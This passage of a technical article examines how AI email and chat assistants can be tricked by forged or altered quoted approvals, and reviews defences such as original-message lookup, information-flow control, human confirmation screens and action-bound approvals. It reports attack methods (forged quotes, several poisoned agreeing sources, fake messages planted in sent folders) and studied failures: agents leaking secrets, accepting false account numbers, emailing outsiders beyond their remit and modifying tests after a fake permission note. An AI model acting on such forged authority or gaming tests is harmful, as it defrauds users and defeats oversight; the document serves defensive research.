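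As an exception, systems that cannot restore the earlier text can declare the previous body unrecoverable. Clayton and colleagues expect this mainly from services, such as security gateways, that work under contract for the recipient. The details may still change. *DKIM2 Deployment Profile* (Moccia, 2026) proposes dividing DKIM2 into two profiles to make adoption easier.

### Signatures that identify a person

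SPF, DKIM and DMARC authenticate domains. To verify individual people, Kitterman points to S/MIME and PGP (standardised as OpenPGP). In both, the author signs a message with a personal key. In S/MIME, a certificate from a recognised authority links the key to an email address. OpenPGP users often have to check for themselves who owns a key.

Ordinary quoting loses the original message's signature. That signature covers the exact content of one part of the message, but a reply copies only the text, usually with new line breaks and a mark at the start of each line. If the person replying signs the new message, their signature covers the quote as part of their own text. So if a supplier signs a reply that quotes a forged permission from the user, the valid signature is evidence against the supplier and doesn't show that the user wrote the quoted text.

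OpenPGP also has an older format that places the signature in the text itself. A program can sometimes verify a quoted copy of such a message by removing the quote marks, but the check fails if the mail program has moved a single line break.

Attaching the original as a complete file works better than quoting it, because the recipient's program can check the author's signature, and often the DKIM signature too, if the domain still publishes the key. A supplier who relies on the user's permission could attach the email in which the user gave it.

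Traditional S/MIME and OpenPGP signatures protect a message's body but not its subject line or recipients, so an attacker could attach a genuine, signed "Yes, go ahead" about office chairs to a request about bank details. Newer formats can protect those fields as well, but the assistant still has to check what the approval was for.

### Finding the stored original

Few people sign their email personally, so a more general method is to use the quote to search for the stored original. The following procedure is an untested design. Ordinary code can do nearly all of it before the model chooses an action.

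The program first separates the new text from the quotes. Mail programs mark quotes with indentation, HTML tags, or a line giving the author and date, but they don't all use the same marks, and a forger can leave them out. The program should therefore attribute every word in an email to its sender by default. If the program misses a quote, the text is still treated as the sender's claim, and the assistant can't treat it as the user's permission.

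Next, the program searches for the original of each quoted message using the claimed author, date and recipients, which may be false. The email's References field may also contain the original's identifier, which is faster to look up. The sender controls that field too, but a false identifier does little harm because the program still compares the texts.

The program then searches for the original. If the quote is supposedly from the user, it should look in the user's sent mail. Searching the whole mailbox is dangerous because it will find the supplier's email, which contains the quote. If the attacker sent two such emails, each would seem to confirm the other. The program should compare the quote only with the new text of stored messages, not with quotes inside them. A message in the inbox with the user's address in the From line doesn't prove that the user wrote it, because someone may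 have forged that address.

Sent mail can mislead when the assistant can send email, because its replies go out under the user's name and usually land in the same folder. Suppose an attacker persuades the assistant to write "Yes, you may confirm such changes" to a supplier. A later search of the user's sent mail would find this sentence, and it would look like the user's permission. The program needs a separate record of which messages the assistant wrote.

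When the quote is supposedly from someone else, the program looks for the copy that the user's server received and checks that message's authentication results. It could also search another trusted mailbox, such as a colleague's, if it has permission.

Finally, the program compares the two texts. It first has to normalise them, removing differences that mail programs introduce, such as quote marks, line breaks, extra spaces and HTML formatting. It must leave digits, names, negations and link destinations alone. Let N(x) be the normalised form of a text x, q the quoted copy and s the stored original. The quote matches if

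N(q) appears, complete and unbroken, in N(s)

A similarity score can't replace this test. If an attacker replaces all eight digits of an account number in a 1,200-character email, the two versions are still 99.3% identical. A score can help find the message that someone probably copied, but the program then has to identify every difference.

An exact match can also mislead. If the user wrote "You may confirm the change once finance has phoned the supplier", the supplier could quote only the first five words. The quote would match the original but omit the condition. Even when a quote matches, the assistant should therefore work from the stored original rather than the quote.

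### Four labels and what they permit

The result of the search determines how the assistant may use the quote.

| Label | When the program applies it | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | The stored original contains the quoted text | Treat the full original as its author's words |
| Altered | The program found the original, but the quote differs in substance | Use the original, ignore the quote and report the difference |
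| Not found | The program searched everywhere the original should be, without success | Treat the quote as the sender's claim and report the failed search |
| Uncheckable | The program couldn't search a place where the original might be | Treat the quote as the sender's claim and report that nobody has checked it |

None of these labels authorises an action by itself. A match shows that the user wrote the words, but the assistant still has to confirm that they cover the present action and that the user hasn't withdrawn them. The program should put the label outside the email's text, in a field that only it can write, because otherwise the supplier could type "matching" above a forged quote.

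The bank-details example illustrates the procedure in two cases. In the first, the supplier invents the user's permission. In the second, an attacker who has taken over the supplier's account quotes a real exchange but changes one account number.

| Step | Forged permission | Changed account number |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed message | From the user to the supplier, last Tuesday | From the supplier to the user, two weeks ago |
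| Where the program searches | The user's sent mail | Mail that the user's server received from the supplier |
| What it finds | Two messages to the supplier that week, neither about bank details | The supplier's email, identical except for the account number |
| Label | Not found | Altered |
| What the assistant does | Reports the request and the missing permission, and confirms nothing | Shows the user both account numbers and holds the payment |

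SPF, DKIM and DMARC can pass in both versions. In the second, comparing the altered quote with the copy in the user's mailbox exposes the fraud because the attacker could not change that copy.

The attacker can pass this check by quoting the exchange accurately and announcing the new account number in the new part of the email. The quote then matches the original, and the check doesn't help the user decide whether to believe the change.

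Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no way to search in the experiment where forged quotes fooled it, so the experiment doesn't show how well an assistant would use search results.

### When the original is missing or false

Many firms delete old mail automatically. If a quoted message's claimed date is earlier than the oldest mail the firm keeps, the program should label the quote "uncheckable", because a search could not find the original even if the quote were genuine. But an attacker who knows the deletion rule can give a forgery a date old enough to get this label, so the program must never be allowed to do more with an "uncheckable" quote than with one labeled "not found". Users also delete messages by hand, so a failed search does not prove forgery.

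Similar errors can occur when a user writes from several addresses, shares a mailbox with colleagues, or uses a phone app that stores sent mail elsewhere. The program should take its list of addresses and mailboxes from the account settings, because an attacker could add their own address to a list taken from the thread. If the list is missing an alias, a genuine permission will look invented, but usually the user will only have to answer a question.

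A translated quote can't match the original word for word. If the program finds the original by its identifier or date, the assistant can read that instead. The program can also compare details a translation should leave unchanged, such as account numbers and amounts. A model's assessment that the two texts mean the same thing is too weak to justify a "matching" label, because the attacker may have written one of them to give that impression. If a quote has a passage cut from the middle, the program can match the remaining pieces separately and in order, then read the whole original.

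An assistant can't use the user's mailbox to check a quoted message that the user never received. In the ServiceNow fraud described earlier, the invented exchange was between an executive and the supplier's president. An assistant in the accounts department would have no copy even if the exchange were genuine. The executive's sent mail, however, would show that the executive never wrote the message.

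A company could let its mail system check whether a quote matches the executive's original message without giving the assistant access to the executive's mailbox. The company would have to limit who can request this check, because otherwise staff could use it to test guesses about what the executive had written. If everyone in the quoted exchange is an outsider, the assistant usually has nothing to search. A complete original with a valid signature would help in that case, but the assistant can't verify a quote alone.

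In the worst case, the original is itself forged. Mail programs need to save copies of what they send, so the common mail protocol IMAP lets them place a message in a folder and set its date. Someone who has broken into the user's account could put a fake message granting permission in the sent folder, then quote it in an email from another account. A malicious app with write access to the mailbox could do the same. The program checking the quote would find the fake message and label the quote as matching.

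The mail server's delivery log can expose this trick, because placing a message in a folder doesn't send it. Some firms also archive every message where users can't change it. Neither record helps if the attacker actually sends the permission from the user's account. Likewise, if an attacker already had access to the supplier's email account when the "original" account number arrived, the stored email may contain the attacker's number, and an accurate quote will match it.

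### Replies that a chat server can check

Chat platforms such as Slack and Discord avoid much of this work, because a program can follow a reply's pointer to the stored message.

On Matrix, a reply used to contain a pointer to the earlier message and a copy of its text, which the replying app added for apps that couldn't follow the pointer. Someone with a modified app could put anything in that copy, and an assistant that read only the message body would receive it. Proposal MSC2781 removed these copies from the Matrix specification as of version 1.13 in late 2024, and apps are now supposed to fetch the original by its identifier. A sender can still imitate the old format, so a program should not treat such text as a verified quote.

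Telegram lets people quote part of a message and checks the excerpt. Its bot interface requires the quote to match part of the original exactly, including formatting such as bold type, and rejects the reply otherwise. This prevents someone from changing an account number inside the quote, but they could still mislead by quoting only "confirm the change" from a message that said "do not confirm the change". As with email, the assistant should read the whole original.

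In an end-to-end encrypted messenger, the server can't read the messages, so it can't compare a quote with the original. The replying app includes its own copy of the quoted text in the new message, which made the forged WhatsApp quotes possible. The recipient's device can make the comparison because it stores the decrypted conversation. Signal's apps, for example, look for the quoted message on the device and display a notice if they can't find it. An assistant on a newly connected device may not have the earlier messages, and in that case it would have to label most quotes uncheckable.

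### Agreement among sources the attacker can write to

If an assistant can't find an original, it may look for other sources that support the claim. The email tests in *ClawSafety* (April 2026) show both the value and the weakness of this approach. In each of these tests, which make up 40 of the benchmark's 120 cases, an agent works through a conversation of up to 64 turns and encounters an email that seems to be from a trusted colleague. The attack counts as successful only if the agent fully completes a harmful action, such as leaking a password or using a false account number.

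The attack success rate ranged from 45.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75.0% for GPT-5.1, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3 in between. The researchers refined the emails until they worked, so a typical attack would probably succeed less often. They also did not test comparing a quoted message with its stored original, so these rates don't predict how well the procedure above would work.

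The agent that rejected a lone false email, as described earlier, accepted a false routing number (which identifies a bank in a payment) once five sources agreed on it: two sets of meeting notes, an audit record, a list of payees and a casual reminder from a colleague. The notes presented the change as a routine update that people had discussed weeks before, so it no longer looked like a last-minute request. The researchers give no success rate for this version, so this result shows only that the method can work.

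The strength of agreement as evidence depends on a ratio:

P(sources agree | claim is true) / P(sources agree | claim is false)

If the attacker can't write to the sources, the sources will rarely agree on a false number, so agreement is much more likely when the number is true. An attacker who can write to all of them can make them agree either way. Agreement is then about equally likely whether the number is true or false, so it is useless as evidence however many sources there are.

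An outsider who can only send email couldn't have planted all five false sources directly. The benchmark's rules limit the attacker to one channel per case, but this version used the user's files as well as the inbox. However, an assistant can create several agreeing sources from one false email if it uses that email to write meeting notes, update a payee list and save memories. A program that counts supporting sources should therefore trace each one back and count everything derived from the same email only once.

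A familiar name is also weak evidence that a message is genuine, because anyone who has seen the staff list can use one. In eight of the benchmark's data-theft cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 planted secrets when the files identified colleagues by name. When the researchers replaced the names with job titles, it leaked 19. They conclude that the agent had treated a match between the sender's name and a known colleague as verification.

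The agent also didn't check every claim with the same care. The researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 three web pages with the same design, each containing a false alert. Two pages included an instruction to update a record. The agent compared their claims with other sources and refused, although in one case it repeated the false value in its warning. The third page simply stated that a value did not match the live system. The agent checked nothing and included the false finding in a report to a vice president.

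Three cases can't establish a general rule, but a forged approval resembles the third page because it states a fact and doesn't have to give an order. The program should therefore check any quote that an action depends on, even when the model finds nothing suspicious.

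## Acting on approvals that cannot be verified

Even after a thorough search, an assistant will be unable to confirm or disprove some approvals. The emailed refund request that cites the department head's approval is typical, because it may read the same whether or not the approval is real. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that every way of deciding such a case has a drawback.

### When a true approval and a forged one look identical

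Let a be an action, such as paying the refund. In situation w⁺ the action is appropriate. In situation w⁻ an attacker has invented the approval and the action is wrong. O(w) is everything the assistant has when it decides in situation w, including the thread, its memory, tool results and the outcome of any checks. The assistant's policy π gives the probability that it performs a after observing all this. The theorem states that if O(w⁺) = O(w⁻), then

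π(O(w⁻), a) + [1 − π(O(w⁺), a)] = 1

The first term is the chance of carrying out the forgery, and the second is the chance of blocking the true request.

Both situations produce the same observation, so the assistant acts with the same probability p in both. The first term is then p and the second is 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one must be 0.5 or more. If the assistant always makes the same choice, it gets one of the two situations wrong every time. A more capable model has the same problem, because it reasons from the same observation in both cases.

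The theorem requires that the attacker can create w⁻ by changing only the inputs they control, and that nothing the assistant has verified rules w⁻ out. It also assumes that someone has already settled which actions are appropriate. If a reliable check gives different results in the two situations, the theorem no longer applies, because the observations differ.

The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every assistant will face such a pair. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that many will, because attackers can keep inventing new kinds of claims while each check covers only some of them. Their argument is convincing for an assistant that acts on any email it receives, but less so for one that can only pay accounts on a fixed list.

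A hypothetical example shows the value of checking. A firm's assistant receives 1,000 requests with genuine approvals and 10 with forged ones, and it can't tell them apart. It then gains access to a check that confirms 950 of the genuine approvals and none of the forged ones.

| What the assistant does | Forgeries carried out | True requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on every request | 10 | 0 |
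| Acts on 90% of requests, chosen at random | 9 | 100 |
| Refuses every request | 0 | 1,000 |
| Acts on the confirmed requests and refuses the rest | 0 | 50 |

The theorem still applies to the 60 unconfirmed requests, but 17% of them are forgeries, compared with 1% of requests before the check. At that point, acting on every request was better than refusing them all as long as a forgery did less than 100 times the harm of refusing a genuine request. The limit is now 5 times. The harm from paying a criminal will usually exceed that, so refusing all 60 makes sense even though most are genuine.

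### Genuine approvals stretched too far

Even when every message in the thread is genuine, an assistant can apply an approval to something it doesn't cover. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 100 short email threads. In each, a colleague forwards an outsider's email and makes two requests. One is for an internal job the user has delegated to the assistant, such as opening a ticket. The other is to send the outsider something the user hasn't approved, such as a commitment to a vendor. The assistant had to work out from the email addresses who was an outsider. In half the runs, the user had also said that external messages needed their approval.

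| Model | Emailed the outsider, no stated limit | Emailed the outsider, limit stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |

The models nearly always did the internal job in both versions, so the stated limit didn't make them generally unhelpful. Without the limit, the user had listed what the assistant could do but not what it couldn't, so the test partly measures how a model interprets that omission. Real users often delegate this loosely, and adding one sentence to state the limit removed most of the errors. GPT-5.2's remaining 12% shows that stating the limit doesn't always prevent them.

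An assistant can also learn the limits of its authority from earlier requests. In a second test, with 300 scenarios, the user let the assistant handle one kind of request from one sender. The sender sent up to ten proper requests, then one that went beyond what the user had allowed, sometimes asking the assistant to delete data or impersonate someone. Without the earlier proper requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of the excessive ones, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. With them, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The models still carried out more than 90% of proper requests, so they had not simply become more cautious.

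This benefit depends on the history being genuine. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that someone who can influence the early exchanges may widen the assistant's idea of what it is allowed to do. An attacker who can forge a thread could presumably do this by inventing several earlier exchanges in which the assistant confirmed new bank details.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes another error, in which a program combines parts of two genuine approvals. For example, a manager approves the first version of a contract, later approves the second, and then withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still in force, but the second version is the current one. A program that checks separately for an approval in force and a current version will find both, and may send out the second version even though its approval was withdrawn. To avoid this, the program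 has to check that a single approval covers the whole action.

### Claimed permission against a standing rule

In the experiment where forged quotes fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6, the assistant's instructions let it send email when appropriate. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on an action their instructions explicitly forbade. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven programming tasks each, with instructions not to change the tests. Every task contained a real fault and a test that no correct repair could pass. In some runs, the user's message included a note claiming that the person in charge had given permission to change the tests.

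The models changed a test in 3 of the 52 runs with the note and in none of the 150 runs without it. GPT-5.6 Sol made two of the three changes, both in the seven runs where it had a full set of command-line and editing tools. In seven runs with more limited tools, it considered the change once but didn't make it. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a test once and undid the change on its next turn. Claude Fable 5.1 changed no tests in 20 runs, and its reasoning focused on where the claimed permission had come from.

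These counts are too small to rank the models, since some combinations had only two valid runs. The note was in the user's own message, where real permission could appear, so the models had more reason to believe it than a quote in a stranger's email. The explicit ban probably helped the models resist, but they were also newer, and the note was never revised in response to a refusal, so the study can't show how much the ban contributed.

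The instructions also affected whether the model reported the problem after refusing. Under Zhang's own instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 reported it to a person in all 13 runs with the note. Under instructions adapted from an existing benchmark, which told the model to stop if a test was faulty, it reported the problem in none of seven runs. Stopping protected the test, but the user learned nothing about the false permission. A rule against acting on unverified approvals should therefore also require the assistant to report them.

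### Four controls and the genuine refund

Developers can limit what an unverified approval does in several ways. These methods differ in how they treat the refund request when the department head really has approved it.

| Control | What happens to the genuine refund request | What the control relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that no message in a thread can grant authority | The assistant reports it but doesn't pay | The model following the rule |
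| Information-flow control | The program blocks the payment or asks the user | Correct labels on incoming data |
| Asking a person through a separate channel | The payment waits for an answer | The person recognising a false request |
| Approval bound to the exact action | The payment waits, and only the approved version can go through | Trusted code showing the person the real details |

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, contains a mild form of the first control. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information, not commands, and take them into account when following the guidance of the people it works for. Anthropic also warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Claude can therefore consider an emailed approval without having to obey it.

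A rule like this fails if the model makes a first-party attribution error. Ordinary code can enforce the rule more reliably by accepting permission only from the user's own turns or from saved settings.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control, the labelling method that CaMeL uses, can enforce such a separation. In the simplest version, each piece of data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from both is untrusted:

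T ⊔ U = U

Before a tool call with real consequences, the program checks the label of the context in which the model chose that call. An outsider's email makes the context untrusted, so a model that has read one can't make a payment on its own authority, however persuasive the email was. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a second rule, for private data, which lets the assistant send information only to people allowed to read it.

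CaMeL's planning model never reads outside text, so its plan can't depend on what that text contains. FIDES, a similar system, keeps outside text in variables that the planning model can open, but opening one makes the model's context untrusted.

CaMeL's planning model has to write a program for handling a tool's output before seeing any of that output. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), developers must therefore describe the format of every tool's output in advance, which is a modest, one-time job. But nobody can describe in advance what a colleague's email will ask for. If the user says "pay whatever the department head has approved", the planning model needs information from text it can't read.

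A system that blocks every payment based on an outside email sets p = 0 in the theorem. It carries out no forged requests, but it also blocks every genuine one unless it asks a person. Kolluri and colleagues report that information-flow control has reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider that comparison unfair because, in practice, an assistant without this protection would ask a person before every consequential action. They therefore counted how many approvals each design needed and how many tasks it completed without any.

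| Design, using the model o3-mini | Approvals across the completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |

Prudentia, the researchers' own design, completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval. It gives the planning model information about the labels and rules, so the model can look for a plan that follows them. All these figures assume that a person would reject every harmful request, and no people took part in the tests.

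Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole email, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user then answers one question instead of ten. This is risky for a reply chain. A user who endorses an email because the supplier really sent it would also endorse any forged permission quoted below the message. An endorsement screen would need to show the quotes separately, along with the results of any search for their originals.

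The drawbacks of separation depend on the task. On WASP, a benchmark that uses imitation forum and programming sites, attackers diverted an ordinary assistant in 14.6–61.1% of cases. Prudentia stopped every attack without asking for approval. But the users' tasks were only to post a comment or vote for a post. The assistant could do this without reading any outside text, whereas an assistant must read emailed approvals to act on them.

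### Asking a person

A question to the user helps only if the attacker can't answer it. In the two-week test of OpenClaw assistants described earlier, two assistants rightly distrusted an email, then tried to verify their owner by asking a Discord account that might itself have been compromised. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) uses this case to argue for confirmation outside the assistant's reach. The program also has to ask the right person. In the refund example, the user may not know what the department head approved, so the program should ask the department head, using the address in the company directory rather than the one in the email.

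People also make mistakes when they answer approval requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an assistant, using one of four screens. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user allows the assistant to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the assistant to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and it then asks to send the file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer has to know how the assistant made the file to spot the violation.

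| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

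People with more evidence approved fewer unsafe requests, but took longer and found the work harder. The benefit of reorganising the facts is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

These rates give a rough idea of what asking a person would achieve in the earlier example. With the best screen, the person would need about 33 minutes to review the 60 unconfirmed requests. They would approve about two of the 10 forgeries and block about seven of the 50 true requests. Refusing all 60 would stop every forgery but also block all 50 true requests. Asking about all 1,010 requests would take more than nine hours. The estimate is probably optimistic, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and people who rarely see a bad request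 tend to pay less attention.

Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor behind their best screen to block actions automatically. With one model, unsafe actions went through in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52. With another, they went through in 7, down from 58. Each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. When the monitor's records were incomplete and it blocked whatever it couldn't judge, completion of legitimate tasks fell to 76.7%. It therefore makes sense to have code block clear violations and people judge uncertain cases.

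### Binding the answer to one action

A person's "yes" can still authorise the wrong thing if the assistant describes the action badly or changes it after approval. European payment rules address a similar problem by linking each payment code to a specific amount and payee, both of which the payer must be able to see. Kodathala and colleagues apply this idea to assistants in a system called ASU.

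When the assistant proposes a consequential action, a program on a separate machine turns the action into a standard record and hashes it. The program sends the user's phone a card generated from the record. If the user agrees, a key on the phone signs a value that includes the hash. The program then carries out the action in the stored record once, and rejects any changed version the assistant sends later.

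In scripted attacks, an approval that covered a whole session never stopped the assistant from changing the action, reusing the approval or applying it to a new recipient. ASU stopped all three attacks.

The source of the description also affected whether models approved an action. In one test, the user asked the assistant to email a report to their boss, and the compromised assistant added a hidden copy to another address. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models to approve or refuse the action. All 15 approved it when they read the assistant's own description, which left out the hidden copy, but refused it when they read the card. Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% from the assistant's descriptions and 98% from the cards. They also refused 16% of harmless requests on the cards, or 2% if refusals caused by the researchers' placeholder text are excluded.

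The card can also show the assistant's explanation, in a box marked as untrusted. In tests based on AgentDojo, attacks with a false explanation succeeded 3% of the time against a simulated person who compared the card with the task. They succeeded 54% of the time against one who believed the explanation, so the card did not help in that case. Removing the explanation lowered that rate to 5%. An honest assistant that misreads a thread creates the same danger, as did the dialogs in the GitHub attack. The card should therefore leave out explanations such as "you approved this on Tuesday" unless the program can show the stored original.

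In tests of ASU, a simulated person approved a harmful request in 45–60% of trials when a compromised assistant kept sending requests, even with limits on how many it could send. Using a phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the user's computer, although the tests never let the attacker control the computer's display. The tests also involved no real people, so they didn't measure how often users would read the card. A card can't establish that an account belongs to the supplier, so in the bank-details example it should show the old account number next to the new one and tell the user to confirm the change by phone.

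Many existing tools offer weaker protection. Kodathala and colleagues tested the approval steps in popular software for building assistants. They could test whether an approval was tied to a specific action in eight of the tools. Three tied it fully, one did so partly, and four allowed the action to change after approval. None of the seven tools tested for repeated approval requests limited them, and five let an assistant raise 20 requests in a single turn.

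Santos-Grueiro found similar faults in 17 security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The vendors have since fixed all of these faults. In 12 of the advisories, the approval had never covered what the product did, for example because the screen hid part of a command. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice when an approval, or a fact it depends on, changes during a task. The instructions allowed the models to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Without notice that something had changed, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised action in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With timely notice, these numbers fell to 1 and 0. A tool for checking the status helped much less when the models didn't use it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked in 34 runs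 and completed 2 unauthorised actions, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked in only 12 and completed 22.

When the service that carried out the action rechecked the approval itself, it allowed no unauthorised actions, as its design required. The extra checks added less than a millisecond on average. The service should do the checking because even a careful model may act on an approval that was valid when the model read it but no longer is.

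### Strict separation and useful assistants

The case for strict separation is that persuasion can't defeat it. Trained resistance and detectors only make an attack less likely to work. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study in which attackers got past one combination of trained defences every time and past 12 other defences with similar ease. With correct labels and rules, no wording in an email can authorise a payment. Separation can also save people work, since the program doesn't have to ask them about actions it can show are safe.

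The argument against strict separation is that people use assistants to deal with what others write, including genuine approvals. *AgentDyn* (2026) notes that most third-party instructions are harmless and useful, such as a shop's request to log in before paying, but that security benchmarks rarely include them. A defence can therefore score well by sticking to its first plan. If so, the measured losses in task completion may understate how much strict separation hinders ordinary work.

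Both arguments have merit, but they mostly concern different uses of a thread. An assistant needs the thread to learn what someone wants, which invoice they mean and when it is due, but rarely to learn what it is allowed to do. When another person does have authority, the user can establish that in advance, for example with a rule that the department head may approve refunds of up to €200 by writing from a particular company account.

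Ordinary code can then check the sender and the amount, and count only the new text in the department head's own email. A genuine approval goes through without a question, but the same words quoted in a stranger's email don't. The authority comes from the user's rule, and the email supplies a fact that the program can check. Genuine and forged approvals of these refunds no longer look identical, so the theorem doesn't apply unless someone has taken over the department head's account. Even then, the limit caps the loss on each refund, though the rule would also need a cap on the monthly total to stop an attacker from making many small claims.

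None of these studies tests such a rule, and writing one would take some effort. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that users usually delegate in casual and ambiguous language, which ordinary code can't enforce. An assistant could draft an exact rule from a casual request, but the user would have to approve it before the assistant reads any of the messages it covers. Otherwise, an attacker's email could influence the draft.
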